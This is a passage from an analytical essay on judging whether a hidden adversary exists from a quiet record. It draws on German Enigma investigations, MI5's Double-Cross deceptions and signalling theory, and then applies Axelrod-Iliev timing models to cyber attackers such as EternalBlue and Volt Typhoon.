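The Allies had partly staged the events that the German investigators examined. Allied commanders could act on Ultra only if a second source, such as a prisoner's statement or a bearing on a radio signal, could explain how they knew. Before attacking a U-boat, the Allies usually sent an aircraft to "discover" it, so that the Germans had another explanation for the attack. Few people received the decrypts, and those who did often saw them disguised as reports from a fictitious agent called Boniface.

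Bletchley Park also combined information from different messages, which made leaks hard to trace. The German ship *Schorndorf* rarely transmitted, and codebreakers had not solved her messages, but they had read the orders to two U-boats sent to support her. The Allies used those orders to sink the ship. A German officer who examined only the ship's messages would have found nothing wrong.

When the Allies had no cover story for an attack, they sometimes had to pass over the target. In June 1941 the Royal Navy used decrypts to hunt down the supply ships Germany had stationed in the Atlantic for the battleship *Bismarck*. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, left two alone so that the operation would not look suspiciously complete. British warships then came across both by chance.

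Historians reject the best-known story of restraint. F. W. Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, claimed in *The Ultra Secret* (1974) that Churchill knew hours in advance that German bombers would attack Coventry on 14 November 1940 and sacrificed the city to protect Ultra. GlobalSpec's *The German Enigma Cipher Machine* warns that Winterbotham relied almost entirely on memory and made several errors. Decrypts had given warning of a large raid under a code name but had not clearly identified Coventry as the target. Churchill returned to London that afternoon because he expected the attack there. Winterbotham's account also misrepresents the usual policy, which was to find a cover story that allowed the Allies to act.

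The Allies did not always have a convincing cover story for how they found their targets. In March 1944 they sank a submarine and the tanker *Brake* at a meeting point in the Indian Ocean without one. According to Meyer, this set off a crisis in the German navy, which responded by issuing special settings to each U-boat.

Secrecy after the war misled some of the same people again. Ratcliff recounts that Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the navy's radio intelligence service, was still defending Enigma in 1970. He argued that the Allies would never have kept quiet about breaking it, and that his service would have seen signs of the break in the Allied messages it deciphered. In both arguments he inferred from a lack of evidence that Enigma was secure, but the British had taken great care to hide such evidence. The British government admitted in 1974 that the Allies had broken Enigma.

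### Counting keys instead of testing practice

Much of the Germans' confidence came from the enormous number of possible settings. The US Navy study calculated it for the four-rotor naval machine:

plugboard arrangements × rotor orders × choices of reflector and fourth rotor × fourth-rotor positions × positions of the moving rotors

= 150,738,274,937,250 × 336 × 4 × 26 × 17,576 ≈ 9.3 × 10²²

The reflector was a fixed part that sent the current back through the rotors. A machine that tried a billion settings a second would need almost three million years to try them all.

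The codebreakers could find the settings without trying every combination. They guessed part of a message's text, which they called a crib, and used a machine called a bombe to look for rotor positions consistent with it. Most wrong positions led to contradictions under every plugboard arrangement, so the bombe did not have to test the arrangements one by one. Without the plugboard, about 614 million combinations remain, which enough machines could search. The title of Ratcliff's (2003) article, *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, describes the Germans' mistake, and its subtitle adds that they had neglected "the practical mathematics of cipher machines".

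The Allies got their cribs from German habits. Operators sent the same text in several keys without rewording it, so a message that the Allies had read in one key gave them a long crib for another. Operators also used standard phrases over and over. German cryptanalysts captured at the end of the war maintained that Enigma was unbreakable if operators followed instructions. But *German Naval Ciphers* points out that the instructions told operators to repeat identical phrases, so the investigators had judged the machine by an ideal use that differed from the prescribed one.

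The German investigators' other explanations were reasonable, since radar and direction finding did locate many U-boats and the Allies did capture keys. Their mistake was to accept any available explanation for each incident and then count the incident as no evidence against the cipher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Allies would find one meeting at sea in five by radar or luck, and four in five if they were reading the messages. One discovery then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which is easy to dismiss. If the discoveries are independent, five in a row have a ratio of 4⁵, or 1,024. But if the Allies held back until they were attacking only one meeting in five, the ratio would be 1, and the attacks would give no evidence that the cipher was broken.

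The people who judged whether Enigma was secure were often responsible for it. Maertens led the naval inquiries while in charge of naval communications. Ludwig Stummel, who was responsible for the security of naval Enigma, later ran the communications division. *Battle of the Atlantic Volume III*, by the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, OP-20-G, notes that the same division contained the German naval intercept service. Wilhelm Fenner, of the high command's cipher service, had helped to develop Enigma's plugboard. Even after the war he would not accept as fact that the Poles had read Enigma.

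No single investigator had all the evidence. Fenner had never seen the captured Polish documents, because a rival in the army disliked him and kept them. The navy apparently did not know about the Polish evidence, while the high command did not know about the warning from Washington. The army did have specialists in the security of German ciphers. *The War Diary of Inspectorate 7/VI* (2017), an account based on surviving army files, says that the army's signal intelligence service created a department for this work in 1941 and another in November 1942.

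Meyer argues that the Germans were less confident in Enigma than is usually thought. He notes that by late 1942 the air force's chief signal officer was calling it only 50% secure and had banned operational orders by radio. Later the Germans divided their messages among many more keys and investigated people with access to them. These are strong signs of suspicion, and some of the changes made the codebreakers' work harder, but most protected against traitors and captured keys. An improved rotor was ready for production in February 1943, but officials postponed a decision on it because they still considered Enigma secure.

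### The British cypher that Germany was reading

Britain made a similar mistake with Naval Cypher No. 3, which British and American forces used for Atlantic convoys. The cypher used books instead of a machine. A clerk replaced each word or phrase with a number from a code book, then disguised that number with another from a long table. When many messages used the same part of the table, an enemy could compare them and gradually reconstruct both the table and the book.

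The Admiralty's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* (1945), which drew on captured records and interrogations, found that German codebreakers were reading a large share of convoy signals by February 1942. At times that year they read as much as 80% of intercepted messages. A new procedure set them back in December, but by February 1943 they had recovered and sometimes learned of convoy movements 10 to 20 hours in advance. Nearly every day until June, they also read the Admiralty's signal estimating U-boat positions.

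The Admiralty had been less complacent than the German navy. Its instructions had once described its best cyphers as unbreakable if users obeyed a few simple rules, but in 1941 it told the fleet this was no longer entirely true. It knew the tables for No. 3 were being used for too many messages, and by February 1943 it was replacing them every ten days. By April it assumed the Germans had reconstructed much of the code book. But it had no proof that they were reading current messages, and new books took months to produce and distribute. In May it asked the US Navy, which refused, to use other British cyphers for convoy escorts in the meantime.

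OP-20-G's *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5* describes how the proof came from decrypted German messages. On 18 February 1943 the U-boat command suddenly gave up waiting for one convoy and, within half an hour, rearranged three groups of U-boats to intercept another, ON 166. American analysts suspected that the command had read the orders changing the convoy's route. They reported this suspicion on 26 February but could not prove it.

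In May they found a German message that matched an Allied signal. The message placed an expected convoy, HX 237, at 43°57′N, 48°25′W on the evening of 6 May, with a speed of 9.3 knots. One of the convoy's escorts had sent a signal that gave 43°56′N, 48°27′W at exactly the same time, with a speed of 9.5 knots. The German position was the centre of a square on the German navy's map grid, which explained the small difference. No U-boat had yet made contact with the convoy, so the position had not come from a U-boat sighting. British analysts independently concluded that the Germans were reading Naval Cypher No. 3, and on 10 June the Allies replaced it with No. 5.

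The analysts might have found proof sooner if they had received all of their own side's signals. They could read German orders, but they identified the escort's report only after gaining access to the convoy files. In three earlier cases, which British analysts later confirmed, they had never received the compromised Allied message.

Even a close match between a German message and an Allied signal does not always identify which cipher was broken. In October and November 1943, OP-20-G matched two German messages to signals in Naval Cypher No. 5 and concluded that this cipher was compromised too. The Admiralty review found no German success against any edition of Naval Cypher after June. Both matches involved meeting points or routes for ships that had lost their convoy, and the Allies also broadcast this information to merchant ships in a weaker code. The Germans had often read that code,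 so it may have been the source of both leaks.

### Evidence that was available at the time

German investigators could have made a similar comparison in the spring of 1943, when they had both the Admiralty's daily estimates of U-boat positions and the real positions. The most informative cases would have been U-boats that had neither transmitted nor met an aircraft, because radar and direction finding could not explain an accurate estimate of their positions. Dönitz's reference to doubtful cases suggests that his staff did make some such comparison, and the two or three cases he set aside deserved the closest study.

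Other observations could have separated the remaining explanations:

| Observation | Radar or direction finding | Captured keys | Traitor supplying keys | Broken cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy arrives at a remote meeting point where no U-boat has transmitted | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Such arrivals continue after the captured keys expire | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
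| Leaks appear in many keys, each held by different people | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |

The navy repeatedly changed its keys and procedures but treated the changes mainly as repairs. It could also have used them as tests by recording how often the enemy appeared at meeting points before and after each change. The results would have needed careful interpretation, because a new procedure could stop the codebreakers for weeks or months.

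A false meeting point would have been a clearer test. The navy could have announced one in messages enciphered with a single key, sent no U-boats there, and had a distant observer watch for Allied ships or aircraft. The Allies might have chosen not to attack, but even a reconnaissance flight sent as cover over an empty stretch of ocean would have been hard to explain unless they had read the messages.

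The navy could also have ordered a study like Frowein's years earlier, since it already had the machine and its own messages. His result showed that the cipher was breakable, though not that the Allies had broken it. If he had failed, that would have been weak evidence that the cipher was secure, because the Allies had thousands of people working to break it.

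## What British and German intelligence inferred from spies

During the war, British intelligence also had to judge a record of failures by German spies. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, kept catching them and had to decide whether others were still free. It used many of those it caught as double agents, who kept reporting to Germany but sent only what British officers approved. The German officers who received these reports had to judge from them whether the senders were loyal. Most of the messages they could check proved true.

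Under the British Double-Cross system, the Twenty Committee decided from January 1941 what the agents could tell Germany. Its chairman, the historian J. C. Masterman, wrote a secret report on the work in 1945. In *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, Masterman (1972) claimed that MI5 controlled German espionage in Britain for most of the war. He limited the claim to agents, and to the years between the fall of France in 1940 and the Allied return in 1944. Germany also got information from aerial photographs, intercepted radio, prisoners, newspapers and neutral embassies.

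### Looking for spies who were still free

After the First World War, MI5 concluded that the number of spies it caught was not the main measure of its efficiency. It had caught a record number in 1915 and none in 1918, when it was probably more successful. By then good security and the execution of some captured spies had made it hard for Germany to recruit new ones.

The captures of 1940 were just as hard to interpret. More than 25 German agents landed in Britain that autumn, mostly by parachute or small boat. They were poorly trained, and their false identity papers used details supplied by Snow, an engineer already working for MI5. Their easy capture could mean that Germany had no better spies, or that MI5 was catching only the bad ones.

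At least one German agent escaped notice, even though his identity card contained five gross errors. He called himself Ter Braak and took lodgings in Cambridge in November 1940, where he lived for months. In April 1941 his body was found in a half-built air raid shelter. He had killed himself, probably because his money had run out. Masterman thought he had never managed to contact Germany. There were also hints of other undetected agents. A German consul in New Orleans had told one recruit, who became a double agent, to order late breakfasts at a particular London hotel until a German contact approached him.

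Other early clues suggested that MI5 already controlled most of the network. The Germans used Snow's organisation to pay a new agent, and gave another agent the address of a man MI5 controlled, for use in an emergency. They also told the double agent Tricycle the name of their best and most secret agent in Britain, who was also under British control. If MI5 had controlled only half of Germany's agents, and the Germans had chosen these three contacts at random, the chance that all three were controlled would have been one in eight. But the Germans probably did not choose at random. Spy services try to keep their agents ignorant of one another, and might have kept a really valuable one out of all such arrangements.

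The better evidence came from German messages that British codebreakers had deciphered. According to F. H. Hinsley and C. A. G. Simkins's official history of wartime security and counter-intelligence (1990), the codebreakers broke the main hand cipher of the Abwehr, German military intelligence, in December 1940 and its Enigma traffic in December 1941. When an Abwehr station radioed an agent's report to Berlin, MI5 could compare it with what its own agents had sent. A report that none of them had written would point to a source MI5 did not control. Masterman, who could refer only to "secret sources", says these gave the final confirmation that MI5 controlled the whole network.

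MI5 could also learn from the intercepts that a new spy was coming. WW2 Today's *MI5*, which draws on a book by Nigel West, describes how a double agent gave the Germans a false identity in the name of Rymer. When the name appeared in an intercepted radio message, MI5 had good reason to expect a spy using it. Josef Jakobs, who landed in January 1941 and broke his ankle, was carrying an identity card in that name.

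Early in 1942 the same sources revealed German preparations to intercept a large convoy from Liverpool to Malta. The convoy did not exist, and MI5 later established that a Spaniard in Lisbon had invented it while pretending to spy in England. MI5 recruited him under the code name Garbo. This was a useful accidental test of the method, because the intercepts had picked up the effects of an agent the British did not control.

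An example with invented numbers shows why this mattered. Suppose MI5 thought there was an even chance that an undiscovered agent was reporting from Britain. If police work had a 20% chance of exposing such an agent, finding nobody would lower the probability only to 44%. If the intercepts had a 90% chance of revealing the agent's reports, finding none would lower it to 9%. Intercepts were also most likely to reveal the agents who mattered most, since a spy had to report to pass on secrets. If Ter Braak never made contact with Germany, he would have left no trace in German traffic, but he would also have given Germany no information.

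According to Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 3)*, Lieutenant-Colonel Robertson of MI5 reported in July 1942 that his section controlled all the active spy networks the Abwehr had set up in Britain. Many of MI5's precautions still assumed that other agents might be checking its stories. Masterman later thought this caution excessive because it had kept MI5 from trying bolder deceptions. Norman Holmes Pearson, a wartime American intelligence officer, wrote in his foreword to Masterman's book that the Allies examined German intelligence records after the war and found no reason to doubt the claim of control.

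The claim needs qualifying. History News Network's *MI5 files reveal details of British agent's wartime treachery* describes Folkert van Koutrik, a Dutchman whom the Abwehr recruited while he worked for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. He later penetrated MI5 and deceived British intelligence throughout the war. German messages also could not expose people who spied for other countries. Anthony Blunt, whom MI5 recruited in June 1940, supplied Moscow with a phenomenal amount of intelligence, according to the historian Christopher Andrew in *MI5 in World War II*.

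### How Garbo earned German trust

Garbo's real name was Juan Pujol. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he offered his services to the British three times in 1941, and they turned him away each time. He then persuaded German intelligence in Madrid that he was a fanatical Nazi on his way to London. He went to Lisbon instead and wrote his reports using a guidebook, reference works and magazines. In one he claimed that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine, and the Germans did not notice the mistake.

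MI5 brought him to London in April 1942. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, eventually invented 27 sub-agents and wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words. Much of what they sent was true. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of the invented agents reported a convoy leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 had timed it to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay but called his last reports "magnificent".

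Garbo also had to account for reports he did not send. One of his invented agents lived in Liverpool, where a real spy would have seen too much of the preparations for the invasion of North Africa. MI5 invented a long illness and death for this agent and placed an obituary in the *Liverpool Daily Post*, and the Germans sent their sympathy to the widow.

German officers had few independent ways to check their agents, and some had reasons not to check closely. Masterman observed that an Abwehr officer's prestige, and presumably his income, depended on the agents he ran, so the officer defended them against doubts from Berlin. MI5 once had an agent make blatant mistakes to show that he was under British control, hoping that the other agents would look genuine by comparison. The Germans went on trusting him. When agents reported preparations to invade Norway and no invasion came, the Germans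 could suppose that the British had misled honest spies.

By 1944 some Abwehr officers wanted to change sides, and MI5 feared that their defection could expose the system. The Germans would expect a defector to name the German agents he knew in Britain. If those agents then carried on as usual instead of being arrested, the Germans could conclude that Britain already controlled them.

### Inventing an army

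In 1944 the Allies used this trust for Fortitude, the deception that covered the Normandy landings. Fortitude South was meant to persuade the Germans that the main attack would come further north-east, in the Pas de Calais. The agents reported an army group in south-east England under General George Patton, though only some of its formations were real.

On the night of the landings, Garbo arranged to send an urgent warning at 3 a.m., too late to do the Allies much harm. The German operator missed the appointment, which gave Garbo a chance to complain of negligence. On 9 June he reported that the Allies had 75 divisions in Britain at the time of the landings, when the real number was about 50. He argued that Normandy was a diversion, since none of Patton's formations had taken part.

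MI5 says that the Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais through July and August. Masterman says that about seven divisions the Allies had expected to move towards Normandy stayed for a fortnight. Neither number measures Garbo's effect alone, because false radio traffic and dummy landing craft supported the same story, and Hitler had already thought the Pas de Calais the most likely target.

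CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies* notes that intercepts let the Allies monitor the deception's effects, and a German map captured in Italy showed many of the invented units. But the deception nearly failed. Early in May 1944 the British learned that the Germans had tricked an Abwehr officer who was secretly helping the British into leaving Portugal, and had taken him to Germany. He probably knew about Tricycle. If he had exposed the agents, the Germans could have recognized their messages as false and used them to work out the real target.

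### Signals, indices and cheap talk

Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or action whose meaning depends on an understanding between the parties, and a deceiver can send it as easily as an honest person. An index is evidence that observers believe is tied to the sender's real abilities or intentions. Garbo's declarations of loyalty were signals. The Abwehr's private messages to Berlin were closer to indices, because the Abwehr did not know that the British were reading them. An opponent can manipulate an index once he knows that someone relies on it, as the Allies did with dummy landing craft.

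Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a signal can be credible even when people have reason to lie. Suppose that employers pay 2 to workers they think productive and 1 to others. The effort of earning a certificate is equivalent to losing 0.75 in pay for a productive worker and 1.5 for an unproductive one. Only the productive worker gains by earning it, so the certificate reveals who is productive. Economists call this separation, because the two types behave differently. They call it pooling when both types behave alike, so that an observer cannot tell them apart by their behaviour.

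A claim that is as easy to make when false as when true can still inform the listener, but only if the two parties' interests are close enough. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) gives the standard example. A sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and a receiver tries to match it, but the sender wants the receiver's choice to be too high by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the sender can credibly say only whether the number is below or above 0.3. If it is 0.25 or more, the receiver learns nothing. By this reasoning, if the Germans had known whose side Garbo was on, they should have ignored him. The deception worked because they were uncertain about his motives.

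### An enemy who tells the truth until it matters

Sobel studied that uncertainty in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In his model, a receiver repeatedly relies on someone who may be a friend or an enemy. The friend always tells the truth. The enemy may also tell the truth at first, because one exposed lie ends the receiver's trust, but lies when enough is at stake.

A simplified version has two rounds. In each round, the enemy loses the round's value by sending a true report and gains it by sending a lie that the receiver believes. Suppose the first round is worth 1 and the second is worth V. Lying at once gains 1 and ends the relationship, while telling the truth first and lying later gains V − 1, so the enemy waits if V is greater than 2. If a true report can arrive too late to be useful, like Garbo's letter about the convoy, the enemy loses nothing by sending it and waits whenever V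 is greater than 1.

Suppose a German officer assumed that a double agent would lie in half of his reports. Ten true reports would then be 1,024 times as likely to come from a loyal agent as from a double agent, and would seem to prove the agent loyal. But a double agent saving his lie for the invasion would also send ten true reports, so they would be equally likely from either kind of agent. The officer would have learned more by asking how useful each report was to Germany when it arrived. Masterman says MI5 established many agents without giving away anything especially secret or important.

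Suspicion can also mislead. Andrew recounts that in 1943 Moscow decided that Blunt and the rest of the Cambridge Five, its most important spies in Britain, must be part of a British deception, because their intelligence seemed too good to be true. Moscow did not accept the material as genuine until a few months before the Normandy landings.

### When the strong imitate the weak

Fortitude exaggerated Allied strength, whereas an attacker who holds back feigns weakness. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) examines why a strong country might do this in a crisis. Showing strength can win a better settlement, but if war comes, an enemy who expects a weak opponent is easier to surprise. A country's failure to show strength is therefore not clear evidence that it is weak.

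Slantchev's motivating case is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. In slides from 2008, he lists how the United States tried to learn whether China would intervene, including reconnaissance flights, consultation with allies and close reading of the Chinese press. The United States concluded that China would not. In late November it estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea, when the actual number of troops was more than 300,000. By hiding them, China gave up the chance to deter the American advance but gained surprise.

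An attacker with a working method against a computer system faces the same choice. In this example, which uses invented payoffs, the attacker can use the method now or act like someone who has none. The defender then decides whether to prepare. The example ignores the chance that the method stops working before the attacker uses it.

| Strong attacker's choice | Defender's response | Gain now | Gain later | Total |
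|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows strength | Prepares | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Imitates a weak attacker | Does not prepare | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Imitates a weak attacker | Prepares anyway | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Preparing costs the defender 2 and reduces the later loss from 8 to 1, so it is worthwhile if the chance of facing a strong attacker is above 2/7, or about 29%. If the defender initially puts that chance at 20%, the result is pooling, in which a strong attacker hides, the defender does not prepare, and the quiet record leaves the estimate at 20%.

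If the defender starts with a 50% estimate that the attacker is strong, neither side can follow a fixed rule. If the defender always prepared, strong attackers would have a reason to strike now. Only weak attackers would then stay quiet, so the defender could stop preparing, which would give strong attackers a reason to hide again. Neither side gains by changing its choice when a strong attacker hides 40% of the time and the defender prepares after 5/7 of quiet records. A quiet record then lowers the defender's estimate from 50% to 29%. It would prove that the attacker is weak only if the reward for striking now were larger. With an immediate gain of 9 instead of 2, for example, a strong attacker would always strike.

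### Attackers the defender cannot identify

Feigning weakness is easier online than it was in Korea. China had to hide an army, but an attacker can do nothing, or send attempts that are bound to fail. In Slantchev's account of the usual theory, a signal is credible if a weak actor cannot or will not copy it. Only a successful attack meets that condition, because anybody can fail. Many attackers also lack the motive that Slantchev's strong country has to be open about its strength, since they are not bargaining with the defender. Extortionists and researchers who want a reward are exceptions.

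Sobel's model fits best where people keep the same identity for a long time, as employees, suppliers and regular testers do. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had added it after about two years of useful work. The model fits anonymous attackers less well, because they can discard an account after one betrayal and have no reputation to protect.

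A defender may also see an attempt without knowing what the attacker learned from it. *Strategic Inference with a Single Private Sample* (Miehling, Dong and colleagues, 2019) models a related problem, in which an attacker privately receives one piece of evidence about a target of uncertain value, then chooses between that target and one of known value. The choice reveals the evidence under conditions where the attacker follows it, but not under conditions where the attacker would pick the same target whatever the evidence was.

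The number of possible opponents matters too. The Germans had to judge particular agents, and the Americans had to judge China, but the operator of a public AI system faces many people it cannot identify. Suppose there are 50 possible attackers, each with an independent 1% chance of having a working method. Each attacker's chance is far below the 29% at which the defender in the example should prepare, but the chance that at least one of them has a method is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, so the defender should prepare.

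## When an attacker keeps a working method in reserve

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of attacks on Windows that it had apparently obtained from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The best known, EternalBlue, let an attacker take over another Windows computer across a network. The NSA had reportedly kept it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. In May somebody built EternalBlue into WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. Fortune (2017) reported that WannaCry had hit at least 150 countries.

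EternalBlue relied on a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The security writer Bruce Schneier counted eight flaws exploited by the leaked Windows attacks, and judged from dates in the files that the thief had copied them in 2012 or 2013. Microsoft had fixed three of the flaws by then, and it fixed another in 2014 after someone found it in use. The remaining four, including EternalBlue's, stayed open until the NSA told Microsoft about them early in 2017. If Schneier's dating is right, the NSA and the thief both had four working attacks on Windows for about four years, and Microsoft apparently knew about none of them.

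Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state, kept access to networks in reserve, rather than an attack method. It broke into the networks of American water, energy, transport and communications companies. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes intruders who collected passwords, studied the network and went quiet, returning over several years to check that their access still worked. In one case they probably copied the organisation's password database from three servers over four years.

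The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, partly because the intruders had stolen less information than spies normally would and had chosen different targets. The agencies also had evidence from one confirmed case, in which the intruders had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) describes the assessed purpose as disruption during a conflict over Taiwan.

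### Attacks left unused and attacks used unseen

A defender's attack record looks the same whether an opponent is saving an attack or using it undetected. EternalBlue seems to have been in use, since former NSA employees later told reporters that it had produced valuable intelligence. Volt Typhoon did both, using its methods of entry undetected but not using the access they gave it to cause disruption.

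Looking for an attack that someone has already used is different from looking for one held in reserve, because the used attack may have left traces. Once the defender learns of the flaw, it can look for those traces in old logs. Bamber and Shelley date the first intrusions by the hacking group Volt Typhoon to mid-2021, but by February 2024 investigators had found signs of footholds from early 2019 or before. The search was hard because the group used genuine accounts and the network's own software, and deleted selected log entries.

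Volt Typhoon was still active in 2026. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the telecommunications company Lumen had notified hundreds of victims since its researchers first noticed the group's newer system for hiding its connections. The group could rebuild a chain of hijacked devices in under two minutes, and sessions lasted about four hours. The lead researcher warned against treating Lumen's observations as a complete count.

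An unused attack leaves no trace on the target, so reviewing logs won't reveal it. The defender has to find the flaw independently or learn of the attack from inside the opponent's organisation, as British codebreakers did with the Abwehr's spies. If it can do neither, it can try to work out when an opponent with such an attack would use it.

### When it pays to wait

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) treated double agents, broken ciphers, spies and new weapons as versions of one problem. Each can surprise an enemy, but using it risks revealing it, so the owner has to decide whether the occasion is important enough. Axelrod showed that in a model of this kind the best policy is to wait until the stakes reach a certain threshold and then act. He also warned that national leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when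 the stakes become large.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to computer attacks. It needs five quantities:

- s, the stakes now, meaning what the attacker would gain by using the attack in this period
- S, stealth, the chance that the attack will still work next period if the attacker uses it now
- P, persistence, the chance that it will still work next period if the attacker does not use it
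- w, the discount factor, which is 0.9 if a gain next period is worth 90% of the same gain today
- V, the value of holding a working attack at the start of a period, before the stakes are known

An attacker who uses the attack gains s immediately and has a chance S of keeping something worth V, so the total is s + wSV. An attacker who waits gains nothing now but has the better chance P of keeping it, which is worth wPV. Using the attack is better when:

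s > w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the threshold. It is the value that the attacker expects to lose by using the attack now.

To find V, let q be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in any period, and g the average stakes when they do. Then V = q(g + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV, and solving for V gives:

V = qg / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

Suppose a fair die sets the stakes in each period, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.2. If the attacker acts on a 3 or higher, q is 2/3 and g is 4.5. The value is then 3/0.64, or about 4.69, and the threshold is 0.9 × 0.6 × 4.69, or about 2.53. The attacker should therefore wait on a 1 or 2 and act on anything higher, which matches the policy assumed at the start. Acting on every roll would be worth 4.27, and waiting for a 6 would be worth 2.70.

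Axelrod and Iliev conclude that attackers have the most reason to wait when stealth is low, persistence is high and important occasions are rare. High stealth weakens the case for waiting, because an attacker who can reuse a method without losing it gains little by saving it. When stealth (S) equals persistence (P), the threshold for using the method is zero.

Rare occasions matter a great deal in international conflict, because an attack can be worth far more during a war than in an ordinary year. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, and everything else stays the same, the threshold rises to about 9.4, so the attacker waits on four faces out of six. An intruder who could copy a leading AI model might likewise delay if a much more valuable one were due.

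### What quiet periods say about a patient attacker

In the original example, an attacker who holds a working method does nothing when the die shows 1 or 2, and neither does an attacker with no method. The quiet period is certain in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1. This is the pooling described in the previous section, but here it lasts only until the stakes rise.

Defenders should account for the stakes in each quiet period rather than average over all periods. Suppose a defender starts from a 30% chance that the opponent holds an attack, then sees three quiet periods. If all three had low stakes, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 30%. A defender who averages would assume that a holder acts on four rolls out of six, get a ratio of (1/3)³, or 1/27, and wrongly lower the estimate to 1.6%. Axelrod and Iliev also argue that defenders should not judge their own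 vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate.

A quiet period with high stakes is much better evidence. If the attacker would certainly have acted, and the defender would have noticed half the time, the ratio for that period is 1/2. Alongside its log of attempts, a defender should keep a history of the occasions when a capable opponent had good reason to attack. This is hard because the stakes that matter are the attacker's, and the defender may not know them. For example, a power company may have an ordinary week while a foreign government is deciding whether to go to war.

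The estimate can fall over time even when the lack of observed attacks gives no reason to lower it. With persistence of 0.8 per period, an attack that worked at the start has a 51% chance of still working after three periods. The chance that the opponent holds a working attack therefore falls from 30% to about 15%, provided it has not found another. This drop comes entirely from the defender's repairs and other changes to the software, so if nobody had changed the system, the estimate would still be 30% after three periods without an observed attack.

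### Whether real attackers follow the rule

Axelrod and Iliev compared the model with several cases, including Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days, so its persistence was probably low. If each flaw had a 90% chance of lasting a year, independently of the others, there would be a 66% chance that all four would last. The worm was also stealthy, escaping detection for 17 months, and the stakes for its makers were high. All three conditions favour early use, and its makers apparently did use it early.

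Another case comes from trade. In 2010 China controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. It cut off supplies to Japan during a dispute over a detained fishing captain, and Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China, so China could not use the threat in the same way again. Axelrod and Iliev thought China should have waited for something more important.

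These cases illustrate the model but are a weak test of it, because the researchers estimated stealth, persistence and stakes after seeing what each country did. The rare-earth case also shows that a government may act earlier than the model recommends. A defender who relied on an opponent to calculate correctly could expect an attack too early or too late.

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, objected that the stakes are too vaguely defined to be useful, and that the model leaves out what an attacker loses when the victim finds out. They cite the damage to American relations with Germany after the alleged bugging of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. In the simplest version of their own model, where gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should either act at once or never act. When they let the gains vary at random, the best moment could be early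 or late, depending on how large the changes were. But they identified that moment using the results of each simulated run, which no attacker would have in advance.

To add losses to the die example, suppose that whenever use destroys the attack, the victim also identifies the attacker and retaliates, and the attacker loses 2. The threshold rises from 2.53 to about 3.3, so the attacker now waits on a 3 as well. A credible threat of retaliation reduces the number of attacks, but it also makes quiet periods weaker evidence that an opponent has no attack to use.

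An attacker who conceals a capability cannot use it to deter an opponent, a chance China gave up in Korea. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long draw on American capabilities from the Cold War to argue that whether a state reveals a secret capability in peacetime depends on how easily the opponent could counter it and whether the state has others that could do the same job. By that reasoning, software attacks are usually poor choices to reveal, because a manufacturer who learns of the flaw can often repair it. But a state with many interchangeable attacks could reveal one and still have others to use.

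### How long stored attacks last

The model depends heavily on persistence, which researchers have tried to measure from two kinds of records. Lillian Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) reports a study she led at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The study used a private collection of about 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. According to the Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*, the collection came from a company that sold exploits to governments and other customers. The researchers checked which of the underlying flaws had become public or disappeared, and when.

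The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5, according to the key findings reproduced in Infowarrior's *Rand*. No characteristic of a flaw predicted whether it would be long-lived or short-lived. Some came to an end when someone reported them to the manufacturer, and others when a programmer accidentally removed them while changing the code for another reason.

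If the risk were constant, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 87% of the flaws survived each year. The quartiles suggest that the risk falls slightly with age. About 83% of the flaws survived each year up to 1.51 years, and about 87% each year from then until 9.5 years. An attack that has already lasted a while may be slightly more likely to survive another year than a new one.

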